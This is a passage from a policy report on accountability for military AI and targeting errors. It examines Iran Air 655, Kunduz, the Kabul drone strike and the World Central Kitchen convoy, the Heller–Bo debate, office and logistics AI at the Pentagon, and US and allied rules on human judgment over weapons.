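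More time does not always help people catch errors. On 29 August 2021, US forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. *Above the law* (2023) examined US and Israeli investigations of four operations between 2009 and 2021 and found that biased judgement was one of the problems that arise when people rely on aerial images. Eight more hours of the same video would probably not have corrected the mistake in Kabul, but someone who had not heard the original suspicion might have caught it.

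### Giving people the right part of the work

Safety engineers regard a person watching for rare faults as one of the weaker protections. They prefer to remove the hazard, or to add a barrier that works even when nobody is paying attention. Targeting software, for example, could block any site that nobody had confirmed within a set period. At Minab, such a barrier would have stopped the old record without relying on a busy officer to notice its age.

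The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the tasks left over from automation suit people badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who gets the hardest problems and less and less practice at solving them. Hawley's "middle ground" is a military example. The solution is to choose people's tasks deliberately: setting limits before an operation, investigating cases where two sources disagree, and stopping work when the situation no longer resembles what the planners expected. These tasks use people's ability to improvise, which is wasted on constantly approving routine outputs.

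Software can also check a person's decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that combines several sources to show whether civilians are in or near a proposed target. A retired general quoted in the article says that in 2015, approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Software that gathered the evidence quickly would leave people more time to judge it. *Prediction and Judgment* similarly argues that easier prediction makes good data and human judgement more valuable. But people would not have more time to judge the evidence for each target if commanders used all the time saved to attack more targets.

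To keep airport security staff alert, X-ray software sometimes inserts false images of weapons among real bags, and supervisors count how many the staff find. Planting errors in exercises could also keep military targeting staff alert.

### A trial that would settle the question

Existing experiments use students, invented tasks or single sessions, and the field evidence depends on disputed accounts. A better trial would take working targeting staff, give them the software they normally use, and hide a small number of wrong targets among the right ones. Some would come from outdated records and others from misread images or invented reports. The trial would compare four arrangements:

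- software alone
- people alone
- people checking software against the record it used
- people checking software against separate, recent evidence

Researchers would also vary the time allowed, for example 20 seconds, 90 seconds and 30 minutes. They would count how often people approved wrong targets, refused right ones, or asked no questions because no warning had appeared. The study would have to last for weeks, since habits take time to form. Some groups should have a superior pressing them for more targets.

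Such a trial would be large but possible. Under the usual statistical standards, distinguishing reviewers who miss 40% of wrong targets from reviewers who miss 20% requires about 80 wrong targets for each arrangement. If 2% of targets are wrong, each arrangement needs about 4,000 targets in total. Reviewing them would take 100 hours at 90 seconds each, or 2,000 hours at 30 minutes each. The true numbers would be higher, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

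If people checking the same record the software used let through as many errors as the software alone, armed forces should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, and inquiries should stop treating it as proof that they were at fault. If giving them separate evidence greatly reduced the errors, it would be much easier to hold a commander responsible for withholding that evidence to save time.

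## Are people held to account in practice?

People who attack the wrong target by mistake seldom face criminal punishment, whether or not software helped them. Defenders and critics of autonomous weapons both accept this, but they draw different conclusions. AI may leave this existing lack of accountability unchanged, make it worse, or give armed forces an excuse not to fix it.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

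The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that the accountability gap mostly predates autonomous weapons. He accepts that an autonomous weapon will sometimes kill civilians in ways nobody intended or foresaw, and that nobody will then be guilty of a war crime. But the same is true when wind carries a bomb into a civilian area, or when a soldier makes an honest mistake about a target. In his view, accountability is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do.

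Honest mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

Heller also doubts that having many people involved makes punishment harder. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it may not have known about the fault, but a programmer who had noticed it in testing could be convicted of aiding the crime. A prosecutor could also convict a superior without naming the programmer, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Orić case that it is enough to show that the culprit belonged to a group under the superior's control. Once a weapon has failed unexpectedly, anyone who keeps using it can hardly claim not to know about the fault.

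In the uniform example, somebody could be held to account because they knew about the fault. If the fault lies in the connection between two systems, nobody may have known about it.

### Bo's reply

In a May 2025 reply, Marta Bo agrees that the gap exists and thinks it is wider than Heller describes, but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it to things people could change: criminal law aims mainly at intended harm, governments have little will to pursue the rest, and many people believe that some mistakes are bound to happen. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone on a targeting team can escape blame. The analyst who estimated the civilian deaths felt pressure from the commander, and the commander trusted the estimate, so each can blame the other afterwards.

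Bo also objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, partly because some human errors are "forced errors", which earlier parts of the system made unavoidable. She asks how their error rates could be compared when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. Neither gives the figure Bo asks for, since a soldier can shoot very accurately at the wrong person. But Heller concedes that the comparison has to cover people and machines working together, and that nobody can settle in advance whether AI improves or worsens their decisions. Heller says that before a state uses an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat, it must show that the weapon would comply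 with the law at least as well as soldiers. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

Heller's and Bo's positions are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. If Heller is right, the gap is no reason to prefer human soldiers. Bo's main point is that this would not justify tolerating the gap. The remaining dispute is mostly factual, over how often mistaken attacks go unpunished and whether human errors can be separated from machine errors.

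### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system tracked aircraft automatically but could not tell what type they were. The captain decided to fire, about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows how human and technical faults combined. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military identification code and reported an F-14 fighter, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had pointed the receiver at the airfield, where another aircraft may have been transmitting, and someone had to adjust the receiver by hand for it to follow a moving target.

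Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put this down to stress and fatigue, because the display of the petty officer who made the report would have shown the correct height. The officer coordinating the air defences passed the report on without checking his own display. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, gives as another cause that the computer had assigned the airliner a new track number and given its old one to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet.

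The commander of a nearby frigate concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its better radar would show the same thing.

This case, which happened decades before modern AI, supports Bo on the difficulty of sorting errors and Heller on what followed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and assigned the principal responsibility to Iran. He wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended changing the design so that its large screens would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

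Investigators proposed a letter of censure for the air-defence officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it because he thought the publicity would turn a mild letter into a punishment. The captain later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration. The United States offered the families payments "for humanitarian reasons", in the words of a US Department of Justice opinion. The settlement, filed with the International Court of Justice in 1996, comes to about $249,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims.

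### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a nearby building that the Taliban had overrun. The aircraft had flown off course and some of its equipment had failed, so the crew searched for a building that matched a description given over the radio, and found the hospital instead. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew could not access the list during the flight (Mother Jones, 2016). No account of the attack mentions AI, but as at Minab, information that would have stopped the attack existed and did not reach the people who needed it.

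US forces in Afghanistan investigated their own attack on a hospital in Kunduz, and the Defense Department rejected calls for an independent inquiry (RFE/RL, 2016). The investigators called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn’t exist" (The Recorder, 2016). They found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Service Members Disciplined for Kunduz Strike*), but concluded that there had been no war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

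The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, for a deadly attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital. It suspended one officer from command, reprimanded seven people in writing, and sent six to counselling and two to retraining courses (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital*, 2016). Some of these measures could end a career, but nobody faced a court-martial.

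Payments were $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. Unlike the Afghan families, the families of the Iranian passengers had a government that brought a case before an international court, and after eight years they received about 40 times as much for each death.

### Kabul and the World Central Kitchen convoy

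On 29 August 2021, a drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians. People chose the car after watching video, and no automated target selection is known to have been involved. Three days later General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that the driver worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers.

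Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. He worked for the Defense Department but outside the command that had carried it out. He found poor communication and confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. He noted that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss at the time. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. The Pentagon offered the family payments of an undisclosed amount and help in leaving Afghanistan.

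On 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone crew fired on three cars belonging to the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The group had cleared its route with the army, but the details had not reached the people who ordered the strikes. The crew had also mistaken a bag for a gun. The army's own fact-finding team, led by a retired general, reported within four days. The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others, including the head of its Southern Command, and passed the findings to its chief lawyer. It did not announce any compensation alongside the findings. The team found that people had misread drone video and ignored procedures, and did not mention AI.

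World Central Kitchen asked for an independent commission. Australia, which had lost a citizen, appointed its former defence chief Mark Binskin to review the Israeli response, and he largely agreed with the army about what had gone wrong. The Israeli response was unusually fast. By that week the United Nations had counted 196 aid workers killed in Gaza, most of them Palestinian, and few of those deaths had led to published findings. Six of the seven people in the convoy were foreigners whose governments demanded answers.

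### What investigators blamed

| Case | People | Procedures | Equipment | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Crew misreported the aircraft's identity and height under stress | Weak checks on reports within the crew | Cleared, though Crowe advised better displays | None |
| Kunduz | Some personnel broke the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement | Crew could not consult the no-strike list | Communications and other failures | 16 disciplined |
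| Kabul | Staff interpreted what they saw to fit their suspicion | Poor sharing of information | Not blamed | None |
| World Central Kitchen | Crew mistook a bag for a gun; officers ignored procedures | Route details did not reach the unit | Camera could not show the cars' logos at night | Two dismissed, three reprimanded |

Only the first case involved a highly automated system. In every case, investigators found both human mistakes and faults in how information moved between people.

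The armed forces punished people in the two cases where investigators said someone had broken a rule about the attack itself. In the Kabul case, investigators found no broken rule and nobody lost their post. The Vincennes case fits this pattern less well. According to Cox, the ship's captain had entered Iranian waters against standing orders after his helicopter reported coming under fire. He still received no sanction.

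An officer who approves a target that both the software and the procedure have cleared has broken no rule. If the pattern above holds for AI, investigators would see a mistaken approval as similar to the mistake at Kabul, even if a glance at a recent image would have exposed it. To get a different result, a force would have to write that check into its rules beforehand, so that skipping it became a breach.

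Better-known cases also tend to be those in which someone was held to account. In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. The assessments support Heller's premise more strongly than any of the four cases does, although many of them rejected the report of casualties.

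### When armed forces investigate themselves

The best argument for letting armed forces investigate themselves is that they hold the evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry into the Vincennes, had the ship's data tapes, which contradicted the crew's account that the airliner was descending. An outsider relying on witnesses might have believed the crew. The inquiries into Kunduz and the Gaza convoy also published findings that embarrassed the forces concerned.

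Such inquiries may also lack independence. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and he reported to the general who commanded the region. The senior officers and officials who decide whom to punish after an inquiry may have contributed to the error through their own decisions about pace, staffing or deployment. A punishment can also be dropped while the finding of error stands, as happened when Carlucci withdrew the letter of censure.

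Investigators also miss evidence when they do not visit the site of a strike. In the files that The New York Times obtained, they had made such a visit only once. Residents can explain that a building is a school or that a driver works for an aid group, which drone video may not show.

Secrecy then limits which mistakes others can correct. Crowe told reporters in 1988 that the Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The first public version of the report also left out that the ship had entered Iranian waters. In Kabul, journalists could check the official story because they could reach the house and the driver's employer. They would find it much harder to check which version of a model had marked a car, or what an officer had seen beside the mark.

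The company that supplies an AI model may not know how the military used it. According to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, but that "a human made that final call, not Claude". Relatives of the dead cannot learn from that statement who made the decision or what information that person had.

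Congress can apply some pressure. By late June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation and two others on civilian harm in Yemen. Outside groups can also help by identifying the dead, though a list of names does not establish who approved the target. The Associated Press cited Airwars' list of the Minab dead in its reconstruction of the strike, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

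### The loss of civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon responded to the Kabul strike mainly with reform instead of punishment. In August 2022 Austin approved a plan to place civilian harm specialists at military commands, set up a centre to study past incidents, keep better records and have staff challenge assumptions before a strike. Said had recommended similar measures. A reasonable case for this approach is that people who fear for their careers may hide mistakes that others could learn from.

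But it depends on keeping the people who do the learning. Amnesty International USA writes that the Trump administration "slashed" these programmes in 2025 and wants them restored. As the Minab case showed, the teams shrank to fewer than 20 people across the department. Nobody can prove that a larger team would have caught the error at Minab, because it might not have looked at that target either. But checking what surrounds a target was part of the teams' work, and their reason for doing it did not depend on how many targets the force needed.

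The cuts also weaken accountability after an attack, because a force that neither punishes mistakes nor pays people to study them has few other ways to answer for a strike. The specialists received reports from outside groups, compared them with strike logs and helped commanders respond to families. With fewer specialists, more reports go unexamined and are left out of the official count.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

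The four cases and the Pentagon's files show how institutions respond to mistaken attacks, but not whether AI makes such attacks more or less frequent, because nobody has published the total number of comparable attacks with and without it. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because their fame depends partly on who died and who was able to investigate.

To test Heller's comparison, an armed force would have to record for every attack whether software proposed or ranked the target, what other evidence the reviewer saw, and how long the review took. It would have to look for civilian harm in the same way whether or not software helped select the target. For every attack that wrongly hit civilians, it would also have to record the cause, any sanctions and any payments. It could meet Bo's objection by letting investigators record several causes for one attack instead of making them choose between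 human and machine error.

The number of attacks needed is not large by the standards of recent wars. Suppose 4% of attacks planned without AI wrongly hit civilians, compared with 2% of those planned with it. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,140 attacks of each kind. Testing whether AI widens the accountability gap takes more attacks. If someone was sanctioned after half of the wrongful attacks without AI but only a quarter of those with it, the test would need about 55 wrongful attacks of each kind, or roughly 1,400 attacks without AI and 2,800 with it. US forces struck about three times as many targets in the war with Iran, and they could publish totals months later without revealing any single target.

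Error rates with and without AI would have to be compared across similar attacks. If commanders used AI mainly for tanks in open country and left city apartments to human analysts, the software would look safer than it is. A harder problem is that a force can count only the harm it discovers. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars put the number above 8,000. If AI lets a force attack more places than its remaining staff can examine afterwards, the official error rate could fall simply because more errors go unnoticed.

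## Do office, logistics and medical systems need the same accountability?

An armed force could record what each reviewer saw, and for how long, for a few thousand attacks, but it could hardly do so for everything its staff do with AI in offices, depots and hospitals. It therefore has to work out which of these decisions need checks as strict as those for an attack.

### What the software does away from combat

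The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It began with Google's Gemini. Two more models arrived in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Staff had also built 100,000 agents with it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from another official. The two figures cannot both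 be counts of individual people, but either would mean that more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

Some of the office writing done with AI matters outside the office. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the use of AI to write documents that Congress uses to oversee the department. An invented figure in one of them could mislead Congress when it judges the Pentagon's conduct.

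Other software does more specialised work:

- Personnel: Salesforce says that the Army's Human Resources Command has approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*. The company won a $5.6 billion contract in January. An agent that summarised a soldier's file for a selection board could affect her career without formally choosing anyone.
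- Maintenance: the US Air Force uses a program called PANDA to predict when aircraft parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them first.
- Purchasing: the Defense Logistics Agency has used models to flag suppliers that may overcharge or deliver counterfeit parts.
- Medicine: in 2024 US regulators cleared APPRAISE-HRI, an Army program that uses vital signs to sort injured people into three levels of bleeding risk.

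### Who approves code that AI wrote

Armed forces also use AI to write software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets out new procedures from the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The procedures took effect on 8 September 2026 and cover business systems as well as weapons, but they exclude early research software until it enters acquisition or operational use.

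Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for any code they generate or change with AI. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

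The section on AI assigns responsibility more clearly than accountability. It does not specify the approver's rank or office, or whether a developer may approve her own work. It also does not specify to whom developers must explain a failure, or what the consequences would be.

Much also depends on who decides whether a function is critical to safety. Few people would dispute that missile guidance software is. A wrong entry from a program that turns mechanics' notes into database entries can also put a faulty aircraft in the air, but the program may look like ordinary office software.

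### The case for lighter checks

Most office errors are easier to correct than a mistaken missile strike. A clerk can fix a wrong address, a unit can return the wrong part, and an officer who misses a promotion has time to appeal. The person who asked for a draft can also read it before sending it.

Heavy checks would take staff away from other work. Suppose each of GenAI.mil's 500,000 daily users produced one document a day, and a second person spent ten minutes checking it. The checking would take about 83,000 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than 10,000 people. Most of them would read routine memos and seldom find a problem. Delays also harm people, such as a soldier waiting for her pay.

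In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes obstacles in areas such as testing and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point about unnecessary paperwork, but skipping a test that would have found a fault only moves the risk to whoever uses the software.

### How small decisions add up

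If each of the 500,000 daily users completes one task a day, and one task in 1,000 contains a serious error that nobody notices, there will be 500 serious, unnoticed errors a day. Human clerks also make mistakes, but a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every file.

Appeals help only people who know they have something to appeal. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, has identified 215 high-impact uses of AI, and that veterans may not know when one of them is involved. A soldier is in the same position if an AI model has summarised her file wrongly and she sees only the board's decision.

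Even a reversible error can do harm before someone finds it. In 2016 the public learned that the Pentagon was demanding enlistment bonuses back from nearly 10,000 California National Guard soldiers, about a decade after recruiters wrongly promised many of them the money. The defence secretary suspended the collection, but some families had already taken out loans to repay the bonuses.

Administrative records also reach combat planners, for example through the troop and supply data in Maven. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose another tool, which would help keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. Much of the data it would need is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats. A clerk who rounds a number in her unit's spreadsheet may do no harm today, but could cause harm once software across the army relies on that number.

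The line between office systems and targeting systems is already unclear in places. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon task force is streamlining workflows in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. The Army also developed its use of Maven for targeting in the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) argues that bringing AI into the whole department changes who has the authority to decide.

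### What wrong records have done

The best-documented failures of military administrative systems predate today's AI tools. They show how much harm a wrong or missing record can do, but not how often AI would cause such errors.

In November 2017 a former US airman killed 26 people, by the official count, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. An Air Force court-martial had convicted him of domestic assault in 2012, which barred him from buying guns. The Air Force never reported the conviction to the FBI, so he passed the background checks. A federal judge found the government 60% responsible for the harm, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $144.5 million to survivors and families.

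A supply error can be just as alarming. In 2006 the Defense Logistics Agency sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The Pentagon disclosed the error in March 2008, and that June Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and top general, partly because of the mistake.

Administrative failures can lead to more accountability than mistaken attacks do. One reason is that US law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over combat activities in wartime. After its 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed.

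Legal accountability for military medical care can depend on where the care is given. Since 2020, US service members have been able to claim compensation for malpractice at permanent military hospitals, but not for treatment at field stations in a conflict. If a triage program wrongly rated a bleeding soldier as low risk, and staff were negligent in relying on it, her family might have a claim if this happened at a permanent military hospital in Texas, but not if it happened at a field station at the front.

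### From a worn pump to a failed rescue

In an invented case, a mechanic finds a worn hydraulic pump on a rescue helicopter and writes in a maintenance note that she has ordered a replacement. An AI tool summarises the note as "pump replaced".

| Step | What happens | Who could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Note | The mechanic signs the summary without reading it | The mechanic, who knows the old pump is still there |
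| Maintenance database | The software closes the fault and marks the helicopter as ready | Her supervisor, by asking for the new pump's serial number |
| Supply | The software finds no open fault and cancels the order | A supply clerk, by asking why a unit no longer needs an urgent part |
| Readiness report | Headquarters sees four working helicopters instead of three | The squadron's maintenance officer, by comparing the report with the aircraft |
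| Plan | Software proposes a raid that needs all four | A planner, by asking when each helicopter last flew |
| Approval | The commander accepts the plan | The commander, by insisting on a spare helicopter |
| Rescue | The pump fails in flight and the crew turn back; a wounded soldier dies waiting | The crew, if the wear was visible before take-off |

The mistake led to a death, even though no AI system chose a target or fired a weapon. The mechanic could have corrected it in a minute, but the planner and the commander saw only a report that looked in order, much as officers may have seen only a military label at Minab.

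That does not settle who is to blame. If the mechanic had to sign 80 summaries in a shift, whoever set that workload bears much of the responsibility. If developers used AI to write the summarising tool and did not class it as safety-critical, the September procedures would not have guaranteed that a person approved its code. Requiring the serial number is probably the best safeguard, because the database could block anyone from closing the fault without it.

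In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that electronic maintenance records for the F-35 fighter were often missing or wrong. The aircraft's logistics system sometimes signalled that mechanics should ground a jet they knew was safe, and squadron leaders sometimes flew it anyway. A false alarm is less dangerous than a false all-clear, but people learn to ignore frequent alarms, as the Therac-25's operators did.

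### Where the public draws the line

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The nine-country column averages the national results.

| Use of AI | Nine countries | US | UK | Germany | China |
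|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
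| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The other countries were Finland, France, Italy, Spain and Taiwan. In all nine, people preferred the non-lethal uses on average and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. That system's rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, but it lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon.

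People's answers were somewhat inconsistent. In every country, they agreed on average that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, with scores from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in most countries, the average rating for the fully autonomous weapon was slightly above the middle of the scale. The question described it as a defence system, which may have made it more acceptable. Many people also gave no rating, including about a fifth of Americans for the satellite images and a third of French respondents for the autonomous weapon.

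The survey gives some support to stricter rules for lethal systems, but it does not show that people want lax rules for other systems. Respondents judged what was appropriate, not how much checking a use needs, and none of the six uses involved pay, promotion, repairs or medical care.

### How much review a decision needs

How much accountability a system needs should depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how quickly the decision takes effect, and whether the person affected could contest it. These criteria are a better guide than whether the system is lethal, which would leave triage and aircraft repairs with too little accountability because they count as non-lethal.

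| Decision | Worst likely result | Reversible? | Time to act | Chance to contest | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a routine memo | Confusion | Yes | Days | The reader can query it | The user reads it |
| Order an ordinary spare part | Delay and waste | Usually | Days | The unit can complain | Sample checks, and alerts for unusual orders |
| Rank candidates for promotion | A damaged career | Partly | Weeks | Only if candidates know | A person reads each file; candidates learn that AI was used and can appeal |
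| Mark an aircraft as fit to fly | Deaths | No | Hours | The crew can refuse | A named mechanic inspects it |
| Sort the wounded by urgency | Deaths | No | Minutes | Almost none | A medic decides and keeps reassessing patients |

The level of accountability should depend mostly on how severe an error could be and whether it could be reversed. If an error could kill someone, a person should check the decision against separate evidence before it takes effect, even if the software belongs to a supply office. A medic with ten casualties has no time for a long review, so most of the testing and training has to happen beforehand. The chance to contest a decision justifies lighter review only if the person affected knows about the decision and can get an answer in time.

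For low-risk work, checking a random sample takes far less work than having a second person sign every record. If 1% of records contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A supervisor who finds one can then look for the same fault elsewhere.

This approach need not lead to strict checks on everything, even if almost any record might one day feed a combat decision. Armed forces can check a record again when someone wants to use it for a more serious purpose. A rough count of trucks may be good enough for a monthly report, but somebody should count them again before a planner relies on the figure to evacuate the wounded.

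US policy has moved away from sorting uses of AI by their impact on people. A Biden-era framework for national security systems banned some uses and required extra scrutiny for high-impact ones. A June 2026 presidential memorandum replaced the policy behind that framework. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum provides no such framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the earlier policy outdated and a burden on American AI adoption. EPIC is concerned mainly with rights and the White House with speed, but a force that wants to move quickly still has to decide which checks it can safely drop.

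## Can rules and records show who was responsible?

Under the rules in force at the end of 2026, a person must answer for what a military AI system does, but few of the rules identify that person. Even a clear rule is hard to apply if nobody recorded which data, software and people contributed to a strike.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in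 Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

Liang points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. The US government defended the phrase in a 2018 paper, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone crew over a town may have an hour. That is a fair reason not to set one level for all weapons, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not state a level for each weapon, which would give investigators a standard to compare a commander's conduct with.

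For connected systems, the bigger gap is that the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve can therefore fall outside it, even if that person sees only the recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security would keep the existing framework and tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

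The CSIS proposal would bring more of the decisions that matter under review, but officials would have to decide what counts as part of such a weapon. Maven also draws on troop and supply records. If the definition included every input, senior officials would end up reviewing those records too.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to complete it and required a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* explained at the time that the existing directive has no testing procedures specific to AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it. It has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it does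 not have to tell the public.

The memorandum also requires commanders and heads of agencies to remain "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. These obligations do not cover whether a target abroad is really a military one. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, which may be more useful to someone investigating a strike. If agencies enforce this, the Pentagon should know which version of a model was running, although it may disagree with suppliers about which changes are material.

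Targeting doctrine covers more than the directive does, since it guides intelligence staff and planners as well as the people who fire. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the military had revised the doctrine. Commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances, so departing from it is weaker evidence of fault than disobeying an order.

### British, NATO and Australian standards

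The Cove compares the wording that Australia and its partners use.

| Force | Standard for human involvement | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 |
| Britain | "appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | Principles of Responsible Use, 2021, revised 2024 |
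| Australia | No published standard for acting on an AI recommendation | The defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to stated values and proportionate controls |

The partners' three standards all depend on the word "appropriate" and rest on the same law of armed conflict. The Cove describes them as closely related but different in the procedures, training and audits they imply.

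The choice between "judgment" and "oversight" could still matter after a strike. An officer who watches 30 automated attacks and could stop any of them is arguably overseeing them all, but may not have judged any of them. The difference in wording does not mean that British forces are less careful. Britain's publication covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to an intelligence program that recommends targets, while the American directive may not apply to one.

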